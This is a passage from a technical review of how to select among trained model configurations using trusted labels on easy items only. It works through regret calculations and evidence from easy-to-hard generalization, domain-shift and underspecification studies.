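To choose a candidate for the hard group using labels from only the easy and medium groups, the team has to assume something about how performance changes with difficulty. It could assume the Rasch model, for example, under which the better candidate wins the same share of disagreements in every group. If the team could estimate that share from easy and medium items, it could combine the estimate with D, the disagreement rate on hard items, to calculate the better candidate's lead there. If D is 15% and B wins 70% of disagreements, B's lead on the hard group would be 15 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 6 points.

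The trusted labels can show that this assumption is false. In the original example, where the marks within each group were representative, A led by 4 points on the easy group and B led by 10 on the medium group. Under the Rasch model, such a reversal can only happen by chance. With enough trusted items to rule out chance, the team would have to reject the model. The team can also rehearse the real decision by hiding the medium labels, choosing on the easy group alone, and then using the medium labels to check the choice. Here it would choose A, with a regret of 10 points on the medium group.

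A weaker assumption allows the candidates' ranking to reverse but requires each candidate's accuracy to follow a trend. If accuracy falls by a fixed number of points at each step in difficulty, A goes from 96% on easy items to 70% on medium and 44% on hard, while B goes from 92% to 80% to 68%. B then leads by 24 points on the hard group. If the log-odds of a correct answer fall steadily instead, A gets about 18% of the hard items right and B about 58%, a lead of 40 points. Both trends fit the easy and medium scores exactly, because either kind can pass through any two points.

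The team can sometimes detect a bad extrapolation using unlabelled hard items. If A and B disagree on only 15% of the hard group, B's lead can't exceed 15 points, so neither of these forecasts can be right. But without hard labels, the team still can't tell from this whether B leads at all.

No test on the trusted labels can settle that. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to choose supervisors, and much the same reasoning applies here. On the hard items where the candidates disagree, A could be right every time or B could be, and the trusted labels and predictions would be identical in both cases. Any rule based on those labels and predictions therefore makes the same choice in both cases, and in one case its regret is 15 points.

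The rehearsal on medium items is still worth doing. If a rule picks the wrong candidate on items only slightly harder than the ones it used, the team has good reason not to rely on it for the hard group. Passing shows that the rule can work when going from easy to medium items, but the team needs other evidence to judge whether going from medium to hard is similar.

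## What do easy-to-hard training experiments imply for selection?

Trusted labels on easy items can't show whether a ranking of configurations holds on hard ones, so a team has to look at experiments in which somebody knew the hard answers. The best-known ones study easy-to-hard generalization, meaning improvement on hard items after training on labelled easy items. Models in these experiments often do surprisingly well, but the researchers varied the training data and compared results on hard items, rather than choosing among configurations by accuracy on easy items.

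Easy-to-hard training experiments compare models by their accuracy on hard items. A team with trusted labels only for easy items has to choose the configuration with the highest easy accuracy and accept whatever hard accuracy comes with it. Suppose ten configurations, all trained on easy items, score between 60% and 75% on hard items, while a model trained on hard items scores 76%. Training on easy items has worked well, since the best of the ten is only one point behind. But if the team chooses among the ten by easy accuracy, it could still pick the one that scores 60%, a regret of 15 points.

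Training experiments are therefore most useful for selection when they report both columns for the same models.

### Easy examples in place of hard ones

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* compares how much a model improves on hard items when trained on easy examples versus hard ones. Its results are now partly outdated because the main model was Llama 2 70B, which solved only 56% of the school word problems in GSM8K even with eight worked examples in its prompt.

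The researchers used four question-answering datasets and seven measures of difficulty. Six of the measures concern difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh reflects how little probability four smaller language models give to the right answer. For each split into easy and hard items, the researchers gave the model labelled examples of one kind. They put up to ten examples in the prompt, or used 160 to fine-tune a small set of added parameters or to train a linear probe. They then computed the supervision gap recovered (SGR) from accuracies on hard items:

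SGR = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

This measure resembles PGR, but its lower baseline is the same model's score without examples instead of a weak supervisor's. The table shows results with examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Easy items | Hard items | SGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
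| MMLU (science and maths subjects) | high school | college | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
| StrategyQA (trivia that combines facts) | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

The main finding is that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. This is well supported for ARC, where two other ways of splitting the items gave 98% and 100%. The evidence is much weaker for StrategyQA, where the interval runs from below 0% to above 100%, so easy examples might be useless or better than hard ones.

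Easy examples helped less when they were much easier than the test items. On college questions, SGR was 0.97 with high-school examples, 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade ones. Difficulty may not explain the whole drop, because the school-grade examples came from ARC, which has no computer science and little mathematics.

When SGR is high, a team choosing between an easy-trained and a hard-trained model can't lose much accuracy by picking the wrong one. Choosing the easy-trained model lowers accuracy by (1 − SGR) times the gain from hard examples. On ARC, ten examples raised overall accuracy from about 86% to 92%, so with an SGR of 0.96 the loss is roughly a quarter of a point. But the loss is small because the two models are almost equally good, so choosing at random would have worked just as well as choosing by easy accuracy.

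Training on easy GSM8K examples gave better results than training on hard ones for easy and medium test problems, but worse results for hard problems. A team validating on easy problems would therefore have chosen the easy examples and lost about a fifth of the gain available on hard problems, though the interval around that estimate includes zero.

The researchers chose most of their fine-tuning and probe settings in early experiments with 13-billion-parameter Llama models on ARC, then used them on all four datasets. The 70B model scored highest on ARC, so this was a little like choosing settings on easy items. The settings worked well enough on the other datasets, but the published results don't include the alternatives, so nobody can calculate the regret.

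They chose one setting, the maximum length of the model's written reasoning, by accuracy on hard test items, which is oracle selection. They wanted the shortest limit that didn't reduce this accuracy. Easy items could have been misleading here, because a limit that leaves plenty of room for a two-step solution may cut off an eight-step one before it reaches an answer. A team validating on two-step problems would see no drop in accuracy.

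### Solving hard problems and judging them

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, also from 2024, compares generators, which write solutions to maths problems, with evaluators, which judge solutions. The models were versions of Llemma, a maths language model based on Llama 2, with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

Generators solved slightly fewer problems when their training solutions covered only levels 1 to 3 of MATH. On 500 test problems from all levels, the larger model solved 32.2% after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all levels. With lower-quality training solutions, it solved 24.8% and 25.6%. Nearly half the test problems were easy, so the loss on hard problems may have been larger.

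The evaluators learned from labels on the individual steps of solutions to easy problems. The researchers had a generator write many solutions to each problem, added up the evaluator's scores for each final answer, and took the answer with the highest total. This beat a plain majority vote, by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. In programming, a 34-billion-parameter generator fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems when it wrote one program, and 10.7% when an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16.

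The researchers concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. The evidence is indirect, because they mainly assessed the answers that evaluators helped to pick, not how often the evaluators' judgements were correct. A majority vote also fails more often on hard problems, which leaves evaluators more room to improve on it. Still, the student in the maths example is an evaluator, so the finding gives some reason to expect it to be useful for judging hard solutions. The finding doesn't help the team decide which of 300 evaluators to use.

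The same study's reinforcement learning runs are more useful for that decision, because the researchers report easy and hard accuracy for each one. In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. The researchers used three methods. ReST fine-tunes the model on its own successful solutions, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse solutions, and PPO updates it continually as it writes solutions. The table lists runs with the 7-billion-parameter model and the lower-quality training solutions.

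| Method | Practice problems | True answers used for hard problems? | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | no | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| ReST | easy | no | 33.2% | 12.6% |
| DPO | easy | no | 42.0% | 12.2% |
| PPO | easy | no | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| PPO | all, with an easy-trained evaluator | no | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| ReST | hard | yes | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| PPO | hard | yes | 34.0% | 9.2% |
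| ReST | all | yes | 35.7% | 8.8% |
| DPO | all | yes | 38.2% | 11.5% |
| PPO | all | yes | 42.0% | 10.7% |

Choosing among these ten models by easy accuracy gives zero regret, because the same PPO run comes first on both easy and hard problems. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 3.5 points. Among the five models that needed no true answers for hard problems, random choice would give an average regret of 1.7 points, and easy accuracy would again give zero. The researchers also ran eight variants with the better training solutions, and the same two tied for first on both easy and hard problems.

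The two rankings agree much less below first place. Their correlation is about 0.47 for the ten models and 0.68 for the eight. DPO on easy problems raised easy accuracy by almost 14 points and left hard accuracy unchanged. Three runs tied at 42.0% on easy problems but scored between 10.7% and 14.1% on hard ones. If the winning run had not been among the candidates, the team would have had to choose among those three at random.

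Chance affects the hard scores too. The test set contains about 260 hard problems, and the winner leads the next PPO run by only two of them. A more basic problem with using these runs as evidence for selection on easy items is that the researchers chose each run's checkpoint by accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. Labels for hard problems therefore helped remove bad stopping points before anyone compared the runs. A team with only easy labels would have to use those labels to choose stopping points too, and might end up with worse candidates.

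Another surprising result is that training on hard problems with their true answers made the model worse at hard problems. This may be because the model solved only 12% of them, so it rarely got a reward to learn from. By contrast, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), as summarized by Kordi and colleagues, used a different reinforcement learning method and found that the hardest examples gave the largest gains and easy examples gave very small ones. They defined difficulty by how hard examples are for language models, whereas MATH levels are human ratings, so "hard" may mean different things in the two studies.

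### Gains that stay near the training level

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten bins by difficulty for models. They then fine-tuned seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They measured each fine-tuned model's accuracy on the other nine bins and subtracted the original model's zero-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy without examples in the prompt.

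Gains were largest on difficulty bins close to the training bin. They shrank with distance and eventually became losses, whether the training items were easier or harder than the test items. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic and professional questions, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse from the middle of the scale onwards. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on the easy ones. The pattern was broadly similar for small and large models.

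Some datasets fit this pattern less well than others. On ARC, training on any bin changed accuracy very little. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across many bins, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

The researchers used five passes through the data, one learning rate and one random seed throughout. This makes the bins easier to compare, but leaves open whether a model fell below its zero-shot accuracy because of the difficulty gap or because it trained too long. MATH is the only dataset for which they describe a change made after seeing poor results. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions had lowered every model's accuracy, so they replaced many of these with correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models.

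### Why the two sets of results conflict

These results look very different from an SGR of 70% to 100%. Kordi and colleagues suggest three reasons. The first is that their measure of difficulty is based on models' results and has little to do with what people find hard. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* also included a model-based measure, and SGR stayed high. That measure was cruder, because it used only four models and compared the easiest 30% of items with the hardest 30%. Even so, how difficulty is measured can't explain the whole conflict.

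Their second reason is more convincing. Ten bins allow larger gaps between training and test items than two or three groups do. This explanation fits the fall in SGR from 0.97 to 0.57 as the training questions went from high school to third grade. It also fits an earlier study by Ding and others (2024), which Kordi and colleagues cite as finding that generalization is best when training and test items are equally difficult.

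The third reason is that the six benchmarks cover more skills than earlier work did. Both studies use ARC and GSM8K, and their results conflict less on these two. On ARC, there was little to gain from training on any bin, so easy and hard training could hardly differ. On GSM8K, the Qwen results partly agree with the older ones. The sharpest disagreement comes from datasets that only one of the studies used, so breadth may be part of the explanation.

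The amount of training also differed greatly, although Kordi and colleagues don't list this as a reason. The older study either fine-tuned on 160 items, with about 12 updates to a small set of added parameters, or put examples in the prompt. Kordi and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters, about 80 times for a GSM8K bin and 750 times for an MMLU-Pro bin. A few examples may be enough to show a model what the task is, which helps at every level of difficulty. Hundreds of updates can also teach it patterns that suit only one level.

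The two studies also used different starting models and metrics. The older one started mainly from a model without instruction training, whose GSM8K accuracy rose from 5% with no examples to 56% with eight. Easy examples can recover most of such a large gain just by getting the model to write out its reasoning properly. Kordi and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models that could already do this. They also reported gains over zero-shot accuracy rather than SGR, the ratio of the gain from easy training to the gain from hard training. If easy training adds 0.8 points on hard items and hard training adds 1 point, SGR is 0.8, but both gains would be barely visible on a chart.

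### Treating each training bin as a candidate

Kordi and colleagues didn't study selection, but their grid supports an inference about it. Suppose a team is choosing between the original model and the same model after training on an easy bin. The trained model usually scores higher on a neighbouring easy bin, so the team chooses it. But on bins far enough away, the trained model scores lower than the original, so choosing by easy accuracy has left the team with a model that is worse on hard items than the one it started with.

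Suppose the candidates are the models trained on different bins. They all started from the same model, so the one with the largest gain on a test bin also has the highest accuracy there. Kordi and colleagues masked the cells where the training and test bins coincide, because those models had already seen the answers. This leaves eight candidates, trained on bins 1 to 8, with scores on both bin 0, the easiest, and bin 9, the hardest.

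If gains are largest near the training bin, the best candidate on bin 0 will tend to be the one trained on bin 1, and the best on bin 9 the one trained on bin 8. As an invented example, suppose every model gains 3 points minus 0.6 points for each step between its training and test bins.

| Training bin | Gain on bin 0 (easiest) | Gain on bin 9 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | −1.8 |
| 4 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
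| 8 | −1.8 | +2.4 |

Choosing by accuracy on bin 0 selects the first model, with a regret of 4.2 points on bin 9. Choosing randomly among the eight would give an average regret of 2.1 points. In this example the ranking reverses completely, so more easy labels wouldn't help.

The real grid is less regular. Where training changed little, as on ARC, the candidates are nearly tied and any choice has small regret. Many bins are also small. A GSM8K bin has about 130 items, so the standard error is about 3.5 points at 80% accuracy. A bin of MuSR, the set of long reasoning stories, has only about 76 items, so the standard error is almost 6 points at 50% accuracy. With one seed per model, the winner could change from bin to bin by chance. The evidence from MMLU-Pro is stronger because its bins have about 1,200 items and a standard error of 1.4 points or less.

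This is also close to a worst case for selection, because the candidates differ in the difficulty of their training data, and difficulty is also what separates the validation items from the target items. Random seeds and learning rates aren't tied to a particular difficulty level in this way. In the maths example, all 300 candidates could train on the same weak labels for a mix of easy and hard problems.

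But some ordinary choices do change how difficult the training data is. For example, raising the confidence threshold in Shi and colleagues' experiments removed hard questions. A student trained with a strict threshold trains mostly on easy problems, so its score on the trusted set may overstate how well it does on hard ones. The same could happen if the team trained one candidate on some of its trusted labels, trained the others on weak labels for problems of every difficulty, and compared them all on the remaining trusted labels. Testing on held-out easy items prevents the team from rewarding memorized answers, but a candidate trained on easy problems still has an advantage on those items.

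The team's trusted set would probably differ from bin 0, though. Items that experts can label vary in how difficult they are for models, so the set may include some from the hard bins. Those items would favour the candidates trained on harder material and reduce the bias. The size of the reduction would depend on how many there are and whether they resemble the items the experts can't label.

### What the easy labels leave out

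The trusted items can differ from the ones that matter in more than difficulty. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe on a Llama 3.1 model's internal activations, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then tested the probe, and methods that use no labels, on tasks chosen to challenge these methods. The tasks included the maths problems described earlier, with a character's opinion in the prompt, as well as political statements, questions without a definite answer and sequences of computer commands.

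The political statements came from a fact-checking website and had two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for left or right leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the answers from the probe and nearly every other method matched political leaning better than the facts. The exception was one group of the combined probes described earlier. As with the character's opinion, accuracy on the number comparisons couldn't reveal the problem, because those comparisons contain no politics.

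For the test with indefinite questions, the researchers mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and opinions something in between. They measured this by the share of the variation in all the scores that came from differences among the maths scores:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

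Here G is the set of scores on maths solutions, P is the set of scores on political opinions, Var is the variance and μ is the average. The measure is 0.5 if G and P have the same distribution, and it approaches 1 if all the opinions get the same score, in the middle of the maths scores. Every method without labels for the test tasks stayed below 0.6, including some that separated correct from incorrect solutions well.

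Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some methods simply learned to tell the two sources apart. But the result supports the earlier worry about removing ambiguous questions from a trusted set, since a method that does well on maths can still be overconfident about questions with no answer. To avoid selecting such a method, the team would need to include some of those questions and decide how a good model should respond to them.

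The easy-trained probe did much better at finding malicious computer commands, at least with a large model. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. No other method got above 0.75 when its unlabelled training data were at least 99% safe. With the 8B version, a probe trained on the same number comparisons reached only 0.67, while a method trained on a balanced mixture without labels reached 0.75. Success with one model is therefore weak evidence that training on the same easy items will be the best choice for another.

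None of these probes relied on easy labels alone. A probe reads activations from one of a language model's layers, and a researcher has to choose which one. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS, a method that trains probes without labels, performed best on the unmodified maths problems, which they could measure only with the correct answers to those problems. They used the same rule for the probe trained on number comparisons. A team with only the number comparisons would have to choose the layer by accuracy on those, and could easily choose a different one. Testing a probe from every layer on both the number comparisons and the maths problems would show how much accuracy on the maths problems that team would lose.

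## Does the best configuration on one distribution stay best on a harder one?

For years, image classification researchers have chosen models on one kind of data and checked the choice on another. Most of these studies have correct labels for both kinds, so bad labels don't confound the effect of changing the items. In this section, "familiar" data come from the same source as the training data, and "shifted" data come from a different source. Shifted data are usually harder for models, but people can still label them, so they are only a rough substitute for items that experts can't judge.

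### What choosing on familiar data costs

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. The researchers hid one domain, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method. They chose among the 20 results using three rules. The usual rule is to pick the model that does best on held-back images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out selection means training again with each training domain left out in turn, and picking the settings that do best on the omitted domains. Oracle selection uses labelled images from the hidden domain. The researchers repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

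The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for plain training on the pooled data and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every domain.

| Method and data | Usual rule | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, average of seven collections | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM, average of seven collections | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
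| Plain training, Colored MNIST (tinted digits) | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Plain training, Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |

With plain training, models chosen by the usual rule scored about two points lower on average than those chosen by oracle selection. Most of that gap came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On the other five datasets, oracle selection improved the score by at most 1.4 points, and on one of them it lowered the score by 0.4. It can lower the score because the researchers limited it to the last checkpoint of each run, so these gaps may understate the regret against the best checkpoint.

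The choice of rule also changed which method looked best. IRM ranked eighth of nine under the usual rule and second under oracle selection, almost entirely because of Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour helps predict its label but the relationship changes between domains. Some settings made IRM rely much less on colour than others did, but researchers couldn't tell which ones from images in the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for handling new domains is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters.

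Leave-one-domain-out selection resembles the rehearsal from the section on reweighting, in which the team hides its medium items and checks a choice made on easy ones. Leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than the usual rule, and Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the gap. The rehearsal is still useful for testing a rule. But a team that chooses the configuration with the best rehearsal score assumes that the step from easy to medium resembles the step from medium to hard. Leave-one-domain-out selection makes a similar assumption, and it lost 18 points on Colored MNIST.

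### Accuracy on a line

A year later, a much larger comparison made it look very safe to choose models by their accuracy on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. They first applied the probit transform to both accuracies, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. The points then fell close to a straight line. R² measures how well the line fits, as the share of the variation it explains.

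| Familiar and shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of it | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and a newly collected version of it | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos and photos from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy often fell a lot on the shifted data, but models on a rising line rank the same on both datasets, whatever the line's slope. On the CIFAR-10 pair, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line. A team choosing among such models could safely take the one with the highest accuracy on the familiar data.

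Miller and colleagues also gave a simple theory of why this might happen. Two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds of points. The shift shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ, and moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(familiar accuracy)

and the approximation improves as the number of input dimensions grows. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier at 95% falls to 87.5% and one at 90% falls to 81.5%.

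The theory requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear trend can fail if an adversary picks the shift after seeing the models. Hard items aren't picked maliciously, but they aren't random with respect to the candidates, because they are the items people can't judge, and a student that has copied human errors is wrong on exactly the items where people are wrong. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the trend to hold in the case that worries the maths team most.

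The line also failed on some real data. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumours, the shifted images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On the wildlife photos, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay, a common form of regularization, seemed to change the line for fine-tuned models. This matters here because strong students are also fine-tuned, and weight decay may well be one of the settings a team is choosing.

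### Nearly identical models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already compared candidates that are much more alike. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from one checkpoint, changing only the seed and the starting values of the new layer. They tested all the copies on familiar ImageNet photographs, artificially damaged versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

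| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, familiar | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost tied on familiar images but differed by several points on some kinds of damaged images. Accuracy on familiar images was little help in predicting which copies would do better on harder ones. For every kind of damage reported, the 95% interval for the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on damaged ones included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with accuracy on familiar images was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that also included zero, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

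D'Amour and colleagues ran a further test that suggests why. They estimated how much the copies' accuracies would vary if errors fell on them at random. The accuracies varied no more than that on ImageNet, but clearly more on ObjectNet. So some copies really were better at ObjectNet, but the differences in their ImageNet scores were mostly noise.

We can estimate what this costs. If accuracies on both sets roughly follow a bell curve, choosing the familiar winner from n candidates gives

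average regret ≈ (1 − ρ) × m × σ

where ρ is the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy, σ is the standard deviation of shifted accuracy, and m is how far the best of n candidates usually stands above the average, in standard deviations. For 30 candidates m is about 2.0, and for 50 it is about 2.2. With no correlation, choosing among the BiT copies would cost about 4 points on images with altered contrast, and choosing among the ResNet copies about 5 points on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, the same calculation gives about half a point or less for either model. How much a team can lose therefore depends heavily on the kind of shift, even when the candidates differ only in their seeds.

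Language models showed the same pattern. The researchers pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models had between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A team that wanted a model to rely on grammar rather than stereotypes would have learned almost nothing from the accuracies.

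### Ten configurations within two points

It may seem odd that familiar accuracy explains 99% of the variation in one study and almost none in another. Both can be true of the same line. Suppose that accuracy on hard items equals accuracy on easy items minus 30 points, give or take a scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a line with slope b, candidates whose easy accuracies have standard deviation s, and scatter σ,

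share of variation explained = b²s² / (b²s² + σ²)

In a collection of very different models, s might be 12 points. The line then explains 144/(144 + 4), or 97%, of the variation in hard accuracy, which would look superb on a chart. Here are ten invented configurations from the top end of that same line, with easy accuracies between 92% and 94%:

| Configuration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
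|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy accuracy (%) | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Hard accuracy (%) | 63.0 | 59.8 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 60.1 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |

Now s is only about 0.65 points, and the line explains about 10% of the variation. The team would choose configuration 10, with a regret of 3.1 points, while picking at random would give an average regret of 2.8. This set is slightly unlucky. Over many sets of ten drawn in the same way, choosing by easy accuracy instead of at random would cut the average regret by roughly a third, from about 3.2 points to about 2.2.

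That assumes the team knows the easy accuracies exactly. With 200 trusted items, each score near 93% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, nearly three times the real spread between the candidates. If the candidates' errors were independent, the average regret would rise to about 2.9 points, and the experts' work would have helped very little. Candidates that share most of their errors are easier to compare, so the actual regret would probably be somewhat lower.

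Lucky results are a bigger problem when the validation set is tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with only two images from a minority group, where a wide hyperparameter search may find a model that gets both right by chance. If each of 300 candidates had a 50% chance of getting each image right, about 75 would get both right.

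A high R² from a varied collection of models does justify discarding the clearly weak candidates. The choice among the rest depends on their scatter in points. If the scatter is 0.2 points, as among the ResNet copies on ObjectNet, the team can pick any of them, but if it is 2 points, the easy score isn't enough to choose among them.

### When the order reverses

Scatter weakens the relation between familiar and shifted accuracy, but it can't make the familiar winner a systematically bad choice. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where the familiar winner is systematically bad. On Camelyon17, they retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher familiar accuracy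 did worse on the new hospital. The differences in familiar accuracy were small, but a training method that pushes models to rely on different features made them much wider and made the downward trend obvious.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one chart, the points formed a vertical smear that hid the falling trends, because differences between networks were much larger than the differences within each. A study that keeps only the models with the best familiar accuracy can't find a trade-off either, because it has excluded the models that do worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data.

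On four of five further datasets, models with higher familiar accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted data, to varying degrees. For scientific papers from different years and bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, this trade-off appeared both between training methods and between checkpoints of one run. Teney and colleagues concluded that in such cases familiar accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training, as well as to which model to choose. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Miller and colleagues had found that the two accuracies rose together across checkpoints throughout training. The difference is probably due to the data, since a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 is a much milder change than a move to a new hospital.

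The proposed cause of these reversals is a feature that helps on familiar data but misleads on shifted data, such as a background that usually accompanies one kind of bird. Teney and colleagues prove that adding such a feature to a simple linear model lowers error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data. A student's prediction of what its supervisor would say could have a similar effect, since it usually matches the correct answer on easy items but often doesn't on hard ones. Teney and colleagues expect misleading features to be more common when the shift is larger, but they call their ordering of cases informal and say that the frequency of reversals is hard to estimate.

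Wrong training labels make the ranking of configurations more likely to reverse under a shift, which matters for students that learn from a weak supervisor. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 image models on satellite photographs in which the region hinted at the label. With correct labels, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data. The researchers then corrupted labels at random with probability one half. Among models trained until they fitted every label, even the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. Among models that stopped early or had stronger regularization, the relation stayed positive but was weaker than with correct labels.

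More training data may not help on a shifted distribution. In a simulated linear version of the problem, a larger training set always raised accuracy on the familiar distribution, but with noisy labels it lowered accuracy on the shifted one. Each wrong label the model memorizes makes it rely a little on irrelevant features, and a larger set contains more wrong labels. This reliance does no visible harm until the shift changes those features.

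Sanyal and colleagues used random label errors, whereas a weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that a student can learn without memorizing anything. Students that see each item only once or twice may also never fit all their labels. But a pool of 300 candidates could include late checkpoints that nearly have, and their accuracy on familiar items is the least trustworthy.

Methods that predict accuracy on shifted data without labels also fail when misleading features are strong. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) bases its predictions on agreement between models, but according to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods fail when groups in the data carry a strong misleading association. They worked when images were split by category instead, so the association seems to cause the failure, not the split itself.

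### Fine-tuned language models

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on 128 examples from one dataset. They took the checkpoint from each run that was most accurate on familiar data and tested it on seven other datasets, some of which contain sentences written to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words.

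The published accuracies are enough to calculate regret for a team that picks one of the seven models by its accuracy on the familiar distribution. The team would pick OLMo2 32B after training on the SNLI dataset and OPT 30B after training on MNLI.

| Shifted test set | Regret after training on SNLI | Regret after training on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI or SNLI (whichever was not used) | 1.9 points | 0 |
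| WNLI | 0 | 17.5 points |
| SciTail | 16.1 points | 0 |
| RTE | 0 | 0 |
| HANS | 0 | 2.2 points |
| ANLI | 0 | 15.3 points |
| PAWS | 0 | 18.3 points |
| Average | 2.6 points | 7.6 points |

Random choice would give an average regret of about 11 points in either case, so accuracy on the familiar distribution was a useful but erratic guide. OPT 30B had the highest MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points, but there were only three runs per model, and the standard deviation between runs was 5.9 points for OPT and 12.0 for OLMo2. OPT 30B then did no better than chance on PAWS, where OLMo2 32B got 66.9%. With slightly different MNLI results, the team would have chosen OLMo2 and had its largest regret on SciTail instead.

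Because these candidates differ in size and origin, Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model through fine-tuning. At every checkpoint, they used accuracy on familiar data to predict accuracy on each shifted dataset, then recorded how far the actual accuracy was above or below the prediction. They then tested whether a checkpoint that beat its prediction on one shifted dataset also tended to beat its prediction on another.

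There was no general answer. The same pair of datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The method deliberately removes the effect of accuracy on familiar data, so it doesn't directly test whether the checkpoint that does best on familiar data is also best elsewhere. The result still matters for rehearsals, because among checkpoints that score equally on easy items, the one that does unusually well on medium items may have no advantage on hard ones.

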